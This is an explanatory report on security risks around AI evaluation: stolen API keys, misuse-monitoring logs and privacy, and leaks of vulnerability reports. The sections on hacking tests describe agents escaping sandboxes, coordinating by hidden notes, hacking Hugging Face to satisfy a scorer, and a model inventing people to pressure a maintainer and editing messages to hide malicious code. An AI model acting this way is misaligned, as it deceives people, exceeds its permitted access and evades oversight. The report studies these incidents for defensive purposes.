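Many businesses test their AI products with commercial evaluation platforms, which often use one model to grade another's answers. These platforms need keys to call the models. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an intruder took 29 keys to OpenAI and Anthropic models from Comet, which runs the Opik platform. The intruder got in with a key from an inactive user account and exploited a flaw in Opik's settings.

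The 29 keys belonged to Comet itself. Based on a review of its access logs, Comet says that the intruder didn't reach customers' data, accounts or keys. But it learned of the breach only when an AI provider noticed unusual activity. Brinsa, a consultant on AI risk, points out that the inactive account had no administrator rights. Comet has since removed the account from every workspace and checked its workspaces for other members who no longer need access.

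In May, attackers compromised a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, another evaluation platform, and probably gained access to the keys that its customers use to call AI models. SecurityWeek reports that the breach affected at least one customer and that three others saw suspicious spikes in usage. A platform that stores keys for many companies is a better target than any one of those companies, even if it has no special access to unreleased models.

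Software that has nothing to do with evaluation can also be a weak point. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) describes an October breach at a coding tool that may have exposed its users' keys. LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets programs call many different models, suffered two attacks in 2026. In March, an attacker used stolen publishing credentials to release two malicious versions. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists Opik among the products that depend on the package, so a weakness in LiteLLM could also affect people who use Opik to check their AI.

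LiteLLM traced the October attack to a key it had accidentally published in May, not to a security scanner or any other oversight tool. It had removed the file but never cancelled the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the malicious version was available for about two hours and that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within hours, the attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models the stolen accounts could use.

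The thieves in these cases seem to have wanted AI computing at someone else's expense. None is known to have obtained a model's weights. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA was more serious in that respect, because Meta had given approved researchers the weights themselves, whereas METR and Comet could end the thieves' access by cancelling the stolen keys.

### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluators can also cause damage even when nobody attacks them. Tests of hacking skill give a model a target and tools for breaking into it, and in 2026 several models used those tools against real organisations.

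The most serious of these incidents occurred while OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but could download approved software through a service on OpenAI's network. In May, agents began using that service to leave one another notes and to reach the internet (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

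OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded the download service and caused an outage. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken control of the service. It repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

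The agents searched Hugging Face for answers to their tasks. They used login credentials that other people had accidentally made public, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

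Impossible or nearly impossible tasks contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. Most of the agents had already found the required answer by cheating. But some had read online that the scoring software also checked whether they had exploited the intended flaw, so many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy it. OpenAI's version of the software didn't include that check.

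In the misconfigured test at Irregular, a model helps a malicious employee break into a fictional company's database. Irregular's engineers had not noticed that the company's name matched a real web domain. They had given the models the address of the simulated target, and in most runs the models stayed there. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, and some reached a production database.

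According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the fault involved several of its customers. A vendor that tests models for several developers can repeat one mistake across all of them. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Irregular says the real site lacked several common protections, so the break-in is weak evidence about the models' skill.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise in July. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

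In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also left public instructions that later agents found and used. UK AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

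Mistakes in the set-up contributed here too. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. These mistakes are only a partial explanation, since agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. UK AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

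Smaller testers have had similar problems. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* describes an agent that escaped from an independent researcher's hacking benchmark. The agent took business contact details and customer conversation excerpts from WorkOS, which sells login software. The researcher came forward and confirmed deleting the data.

AI agents also targeted Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October agents probed its site and impersonated staff during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents didn't reach any private data.

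### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

OpenAI runs ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, to measure the most a model can do. A filtered model might fail only because the filter stopped it, so the result would show little about what a criminal could do after evading the filter or stealing the weights. UK AISI switches filters off for the same reason. It had also allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and Irregular agrees that some tests are unrealistic without internet access.

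The drawback is that the model loses restraints just when its task is to attack something. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Safeguards can also hinder people responding to an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, partly because the guardrails on a hosted model may lock them out.

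An evaluator can remove the filters, which affect the skill being tested, and still limit what the model can reach. Blocking traffic to every address except the simulated target mostly doesn't affect that skill, unless the model needs the internet, for example to download a tool or look up a known flaw. Even then, the evaluator can allow only particular sites, though OpenAI's download service shows how agents can exploit limited access.

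Switching filters off requires only AL1 access, and nothing in UK AISI's or Irregular's account suggests that access to a model's internals caused either incident. Limiting evaluators to AL1 would therefore probably not have prevented them. Moving evaluators inside the company would not be enough by itself either, since the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI.

### What UK AISI changed

UK AISI's security staff discovered the problem on 28 July, when an alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. The institute then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations.

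It resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had made the three changes it had promised:

- **Internet access:** staff now have to justify it for each evaluation, and finer controls limit what agents can reach. The institute already used such controls in its other evaluations.
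- **Monitoring:** a system watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, only the institute's general security monitoring was in place.
- **Test design:** designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance how far it could get. Extra checks confirm that the agent can solve the task in the intended way.

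The limits on internet access are probably the most dependable of these changes, because nobody has to judge what an agent is trying to do. Monitoring a hacking test is much harder. Irregular says the logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security tools flag the behaviour the test is supposed to produce. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

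If one simulation in 10,000 reaches a real system and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have to check about 100 false alarms for each real incident. Automatically blocking flagged simulations would interrupt the same 100 harmless ones. The monitor becomes much more useful if it can also detect whether traffic is going to an address outside the exercise.

Better test design could also make misbehaviour less likely. Both OpenAI and UK AISI link their incidents partly to tasks that agents couldn't solve or had reason to think they couldn't. But tests still need some hard tasks, because a test that every model passes can't measure how much stronger the next one is. Giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck might help, although nobody has shown that it would have prevented these incidents.

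### Whether evaluators do worse than developers

UK AISI found unauthorised actions in 8% of its runs, while Irregular reports a rate below 0.01%. These figures can't be fairly compared, so the gap doesn't show that UK AISI was less careful. The two organisations used different tasks and models, and UK AISI gave its agents open internet access. Its runs also influenced one another, because later agents found what earlier ones had left behind.

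The rate of unauthorised actions also varied by model. UK AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that tests the most capable models on the hardest tasks will probably have more incidents than one that doesn't, however careful it is.

Calculating a fair rate of key theft would require knowing how many keys evaluators and developers hold, what each one gives access to and how long it stays valid, but neither group publishes this. Even counting incidents is difficult. Irregular says that several companies' disclosures all concerned the same fault in its test, so counting announcements would count that fault more than once.

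The time each organisation took to discover a problem is easier to compare, though the cases differ greatly.

| Incident | Who was responsible for the key or test | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of METR's key | Evaluator | About three weeks | METR realised that the usage wasn't from an evaluation |
| UK AISI's hacking test | Evaluator | Up to three days | Alert about unusual traffic |
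| Hugging Face break-in | Developer | Eleven days after agents regained internet access | Alert about unusual use of credentials |
| WorkOS data theft | Independent researcher | Five days | A WorkOS employee noticed heavy use of a connected system |

OpenAI's delay grows to nearly two months if it is counted from late May, when one of its teams first saw the forbidden internet access. OpenAI has far more money and security staff than METR, so resources alone don't guarantee early detection. METR hired a security lead only after its two incidents. An initial scan of METR's own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

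Some evidence suggests that the public record understates developers' problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Outsiders later traced agents' use of a web security service back to at least 6 March, and linked some of the activity they found to agents previously attributed to OpenAI (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, 2026). They also found that the agents had made three attempts to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website.

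Other organisations found traces of agents' activity when they searched. The programmer Simon Willison's running list of what he calls accidental cyberattacks includes the Wikimedia Foundation's discovery that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, and a report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department (Willison, 2026). OpenAI may not have known about all of its agents' activity, so gaps in its disclosures needn't mean that it concealed anything.

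Evaluators have their own reasons to publish selectively. METR showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes, and Irregular waited for its customers to comment before publishing. Still, METR voluntarily disclosed two incidents in which it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. A company under less public pressure to be open might not have disclosed either incident.

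This evidence gives no good reason to think that evaluators contain dangerous tests less well than developers do. There is somewhat more reason to worry about their access keys, because small organisations and commercial platforms hold credentials that belong to much larger companies or open those companies' systems. A developer can reduce that risk without reducing the depth of evaluators' access, for instance by capping what a donated key can spend and telling the evaluator when its usage suddenly rises.

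## What monitoring reveals about the people monitored

The logs that developers keep to catch misuse contain users' secrets, whereas a key stolen from an evaluator mostly endangers the developer's. The logs also cover far more people. Over a billion people a week use OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, some of them to navigate the health system. Hackers can steal such logs, and police, courts and the company's opponents in a lawsuit can obtain them lawfully.

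### What providers record

OpenAI scans what users write and how they use their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its tools include classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as threats of violence), reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognises copies of known files. When these tools flag something, trained reviewers look at the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, so they may also read many messages that were not flagged.

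OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for businesses that build products on its models, and these logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. It also holds account details, billing information and usage statistics. The retention periods below for personal accounts come from OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| Service | What the provider keeps | How long |
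|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's models, through the developer interface | Prompts, answers, classifier verdicts | Up to 30 days by default |
| Claude, personal | Chats the user has deleted | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, personal | Chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| Claude, personal | Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
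| Claude, personal | Chats used for training with the user's permission, without identifying details | Up to 5 years |

Anthropic can keep a safety score for five years after deleting its copy of the flagged chat. During that time, nobody could check the score against the chat unless the user had kept it.

Both companies can keep data longer than these periods when the law requires it, and OpenAI can also do so to protect its services or other people. Even for businesses with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

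### When a provider calls the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic's general rule concerns legal duties more than violence. According to *Anthropic privacy policy*, a third-party summary by ConductAtlas, the company may share personal data with the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law.

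OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police came under scrutiny after eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 over scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

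O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the same account to the police today. Its referral criteria now cover users who never state the target, means and timing of an attack.

Looser criteria will probably catch more real threats, but they will also expose more harmless people. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion users are planning violence, and the software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 planners and about a million harmless users, so reviewers would read the conversations of more than 1,000 harmless people for each planner. These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has this problem.

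The public may soon be able to judge OpenAI's original decision. In December, a California judge ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order came in lawsuits against OpenAI by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia.

### How records have leaked or found new uses

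In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Fortune (2025) reports that Wiz discovered it within minutes of starting its investigation. The database held a large volume of chat history, along with internal logs and secret keys. Visitors also had full control over database operations, so an intruder could presumably have altered or deleted records. Wiz alerted DeepSeek. Its finding does not show that anyone stole the chats.

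A breach in November 2025 at Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, exposed less. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), the attackers got in with a phishing text message and exported customer data. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and details of browsers and accounts, but no chats, passwords or API keys.

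OpenAI received a copy of the stolen data 16 days after Mixpanel noticed the intrusion, and it stopped using Mixpanel. In December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users. Mixpanel had collected the data to study how people used a website, so the case is weak evidence about misuse monitoring. But it shows that attackers can steal users' details from a supplier without breaking into the AI company.

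Courts have ordered OpenAI to hand over far more sensitive material. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wants users' chats as evidence. In mid-May 2025, OpenAI began preserving even deleted and temporary chats under a court order. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* describes users' anger when they learned that "deleted" chats still existed. This requirement ended on 26 September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), although the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep certain data from April to September.

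OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The court settled on 20 million. OpenAI drew these at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI appealed, but a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and the company complied.

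According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the magistrate judge thought the privacy risk was acceptable because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the other side could do with the chats.

In March, the same magistrate ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and recently discovered. OpenAI says Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its own users' conversations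 in a separate case.

A Times spokesperson called OpenAI's warnings fear-mongering and said no user's privacy was at risk, as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*. The protective order reasonably addresses the fear that lawyers will publish people's chats. Removing names is a weaker protection, because someone who tells ChatGPT about a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may be recognisable without a name.

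These chats probably came mostly from ordinary chat history, which people keep so they can return to it. Shorter retention would have removed that history, but ending misuse monitoring would not have. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who thinks a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data.

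Once a lawsuit starts, deleting logs can look like destroying evidence. In July 2026, The New York Times and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company that wants to keep little data is therefore safest if it adopts that policy before anyone sues.

The reviewers may also see more than users expect. In September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

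### Whether misuse monitoring is surveillance

Misuse monitoring covers every user, and the company decides who looks suspicious, whereas a police wiretap normally requires a warrant for a particular person. The company can also change its criteria without asking a court, as OpenAI did before and after Tumbler Ridge. The records can later serve purposes unrelated to safety, as in the copyright cases. People who expect a stranger to read their questions may also stop asking about abuse, addiction or suicidal thoughts, although this effect is hard to measure.

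Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst ways that governance could fail, and criticises the idea that people must accept surveillance as a "freedom tax" in exchange for safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege" similar to the confidentiality of conversations with a lawyer. This would restrict courts and police more than it would restrict OpenAI's own reviewers.

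The companies reply that they need to keep requests for a while because they can detect some attacks only by looking at many requests together. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also mentions state espionage and campaigns to extort money with stolen data.

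In September 2026, Anthropic said it had seen attempts to misuse its models for purposes ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some using stolen customer credentials. It said those cases were difficult to detect without monitoring traffic (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). This is good evidence that people try to misuse the models, but it doesn't show how many attacks monitoring stopped.

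The best-documented successes of monitoring are against distillation, where Anthropic linked thousands of fake accounts by comparing their behaviour. They protected Anthropic's product more directly than they protected the public. At Tumbler Ridge, the software flagged a dangerous person, but neither the ban nor the human review prevented the killings. The evidence therefore supports letting software compare recent requests more strongly than it supports letting employees read them or keeping flagged chats for two years.

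### Leaving the logs with the customer

Businesses have resisted data retention more successfully than ordinary users have. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. By default, no employee could read them, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged material. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

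These precautions did not satisfy customers. Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms had trouble adopting them. In early September, after discussions with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic relented and let eligible customers use Claude Fable 5.1 with zero retention until a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready. That system stores the data needed for monitoring in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys.

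OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions and raise an alert when they find one. OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity and its severity. The customer sees the full alert and can share the underlying content, for instance to appeal a decision.

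When each customer holds its own data, software can still detect repeated probing or an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. But OpenAI's staff can no longer read a flagged exchange to tell a hospital's virus research from an attempt to make a weapon. It is probably also harder to notice one attacker spreading work across several customers.

The arrangement suits cases of stolen credentials, because the customer is a victim and has good reason to investigate. It works much less well when the customer is the attacker, who controls the evidence and won't volunteer it. OpenAI could still cut off such a customer based on the alert alone.

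Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now find staff to handle the alerts. OpenAI has reserved the right to withdraw the protection from a customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It can then keep and read that customer's flagged content. Neither company offers its arrangement to people with personal accounts.

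### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic's Clio lets employees study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what the public searches for but not who searched. A later study of its privacy, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), describes the main steps. Suppose that Maria, a nurse in Porto, asks Claude how to dispute a parking fine:

1. A language model summarises the chat and leaves out personal details. Maria's becomes "the user wants to dispute a parking fine".
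2. Software groups similar summaries, so hers joins those of other people contesting fines.
3. Clio removes groups with too few chats (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users. Counting users matters because all 50 chats could be Maria's. A model then describes each remaining group.
4. A language model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5. A description that includes names or places scores 1, while one with only general details scores 5.

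The original system also arranges the groups into a hierarchy so that they are easier to browse.

These steps hide a great deal but don't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that extracts private information from the finished descriptions. Both the removal of personal details and the final check depend on a language model's judgement, and no step sets a mathematical limit on what a description can reveal. Clio's output is much safer to show employees than raw chats, but an outsider with access to it could still pose a risk.

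The minimum group size also determines what Clio can detect. A new kind of fraud that appears in 5,000 chats from hundreds of accounts should form a visible group. If the minimum is 50 chats, Clio does not show a danger that appears in only 49, or a lone user planning a shooting. Lowering the minimum would reveal rarer dangers but make individuals easier to recognise.

Clio also needs the original conversations as input. It limits what employees see, but chats the company still holds can be stolen or obtained by court order.

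### Safety filters inside enclaves

Gloria Z suggests that preventing misuse may not require collecting chats. The provider would run the model inside secure enclaves, out of the operator's sight, and each enclave would produce a signed statement of the code it was running. Every request would have to pass through safety filters and access controls within the enclave.

If a filter flagged a request, the enclave would send it to another private system, which would decide what to do. Outsiders would receive only a tamper-evident log of each run, with details such as how much computing it used. An auditor could confirm, without seeing any conversations, that the approved software was running. The same method could show that a government wasn't using AI to spy on people.

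Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the smaller company Tinfoil already use enclaves to offer private AI services. Gloria Z sees this as the main reason for optimism, because companies have a commercial motive to solve many of the problems that auditors would face. But the largest models don't fit in a single enclave, and the companies would have to open their software to inspection without revealing trade secrets.

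The signed statement can prove that a filter is running, but not that it is effective. When an attacker finds a new way around the filter, the provider has no record of the conversation to study. The software would also need to remember earlier requests to detect an attack spread over hundreds of them, and that memory would be a store of private data, though the operator isn't supposed to be able to read it.

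A dishonest operator could run a second, unfiltered copy of the model on its own machines, and the approved enclave could not detect it. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" and has no settled solution. Even an honest operator could learn something about users from the timing and volume of their traffic.

Police referrals would be especially hard to preserve. Software in an enclave might recognise a threat like the one at Tumbler Ridge and refuse to continue, but nobody could warn the police unless the software released the user's identity and some of the conversation. A provider could allow this release as an exception and let auditors inspect the rule that triggers it. Users would then have to trust the company and governments not to widen the rule later.

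## Whether incident reports help attackers

An incident report sent before a weakness is fixed lets its recipient warn or protect other people. But anyone who intercepts the report also learns of the weakness, and a regulator may hold similar reports from every company in an industry.

The value of a stolen archive to an attacker depends partly on how quickly companies fix the flaws they report. Suppose they report 120 flaws a year and take a month to fix each one. About ten flaws will be open at any time, so a thief gets about ten that can still be exploited and a long list that have already been fixed. If fixes take six months, the thief gets about 60 exploitable flaws.

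In 2015, Mozilla disclosed that an attacker had used a stolen password to read confidential reports about flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 severe flaws they described, but somebody used one of the other ten to attack Firefox users. Reports about physical sites can stay useful to attackers for much longer, because a factory can't move its storage tanks as easily as a company can update a browser.

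### Breaches at two American regulators

From 2007 to 2023, American plants that held large enough amounts of certain dangerous chemicals had to use the Chemical Security Assessment Tool to tell the government what they stored and how they guarded it. In January 2024, six months after Congress let the requirement lapse, an intruder broke into a device that gave remote access to the tool.

CISA (2024), the cybersecurity agency that ran the tool, told the plants that the intruder had installed malicious software on the device and returned to it several times over two days. The archive contained lists of chemicals, security plans and assessments of each site's weak points. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that anyone had copied them.

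A less reassuring government notice to Congress, attached to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), reported that CISA had kept copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, although it believed the intruder couldn't have seen them. CISA had so little visibility into the "antiquated" system that it couldn't confidently rule out theft. The archive also held personal details of 506,191 people whom plants had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA had never collected their addresses, which limited what a thief could take but also meant CISA couldn't warn them directly.

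The second breach, at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), lasted much longer. The OCC supervises more than 1,000 American banks. From about May 2023, hackers used an administrative account to read its employees' email. They probably had access to about 148,000 messages, according to a letter to the Treasury from the securities industry's trade body, SIFMA (2025), and three other financial lobby groups. Microsoft noticed unusual activity in February 2025 and alerted the regulator.

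On 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". Six weeks later, it declared a major incident. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) confirmed that the hackers had accessed information banks had provided for supervision. Many banks first learned of the breach from the press, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sagalow (2025).

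Banks routinely send the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their computer systems. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, report that some banks feared the emails stolen in the breach could give hackers a "roadmap". JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. Banking Dive, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Bank of America did too. Citigroup did not change its practice, reportedly because it had not been sending classified information by email.

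These reports relied on anonymous sources, but SIFMA's letter confirms that financial institutions disconnected from the OCC and paused transfers of sensitive information. Exposure therefore reduced one form of oversight. David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, called it a "fundamental breakdown" of the regulator's authority to examine banks, which seems too strong because the OCC's examiners inside the banks kept their access and nobody has published evidence that they missed a problem because of the pause.

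The lobby groups wanted banks to keep their most sensitive files on their own computers and let examiners read them there. Banks had other reasons to want less intrusive supervision, and the groups' letter also asked for fewer overlapping examinations. But the security argument was sound enough that regulators accepted much of it in July 2026. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) allows on-site review, direct viewing on a bank's systems, and redacted or summarised documents. Banks can say which files they consider highly sensitive, but examiners can still take a copy if they need one for the record.

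The regulators also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours. The 72 hours start only once the agency has good reason to believe a breach has occurred and has identified the affected banks. The OCC was still going through the stolen emails two months after discovering its own breach, so this promise might not have given banks a much earlier warning.

### Who receives vulnerability reports in China

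In both American cases, outsiders broke into the archive. A government can also pass reports to its own hackers. Since September 2021, companies that do business in China have had to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them, even if no fix exists.

In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced who receives the reports. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre. The centre runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Another partner is a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

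Cary and Del Rosso document how reports can reach the intelligence service from the companies, but they don't trace any particular report to an attack. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws and thought the rule was the likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

The effect on public information is clearer. The centre's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery, published a few hundred flaws a year between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. Flaws reported to manufacturers should appear in the database once repairs come out, so Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry wasn't passing its reports on to them. One foreign company told them that it submitted flaws in its own products to the ministry, but the ministry sent it no reports from other researchers.

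Companies have reason to comply. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, to the group that maintains it. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

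The rule may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read every report, they can start blocking attacks before a fix is available, though Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that the companies have this access. The two researchers still advise the United States against building a similar database, because foreign spies would want to break into it. American companies also fixed flaws in about nine days on average in 2018 and 2019, so early reports would give the government little time to act on them.

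### The suspected leak before the SharePoint attacks

Through a partner programme, Microsoft voluntarily tells security companies about flaws shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that they can protect their customers in time. In May 2025, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing an organisation's documents. Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The first known attacks also came on 7 July, a day before Microsoft published the fixes.

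Attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and investigated whether a partner had leaked details of the security flaws involved. Its spokesman said there were "multiple working theories on the cause" (Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, 2025).

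The timing fits a leak, and Microsoft had suspected leaks from the programme before. In 2012, it accused a Chinese partner of breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2021, it suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email software. Some of the programme's Chinese members also supply vulnerabilities to a database run by the Ministry of State Security. But nobody has publicly confirmed that a partner passed on the SharePoint details, according to The Record's *Three hacking groups, two vulnerabilities and all eyes on China*.

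The Record also describes a similar burst of attacks in 2023, when several Chinese groups exploited a flaw in Ivanti software. Microsoft's programme covers Microsoft's products, so a leak from it wouldn't explain that episode. Chinese hacking groups may have some other way of learning that a patch is coming. One group may warn the others that a flaw will soon lose its value.

Microsoft nevertheless changed its rules, and now gives partners in countries with mandatory reporting laws only general information, six hours before patches come out. Other partners can get guidance 24 hours or five days ahead, and sometimes sample attack code for testing their defences. A leak from the restricted group should now do less damage, but those companies' customers may have to wait longer for protection.

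### Europe's 24-hour rule

The EU has also made reporting compulsory, though for fewer flaws than China. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are already exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for a flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

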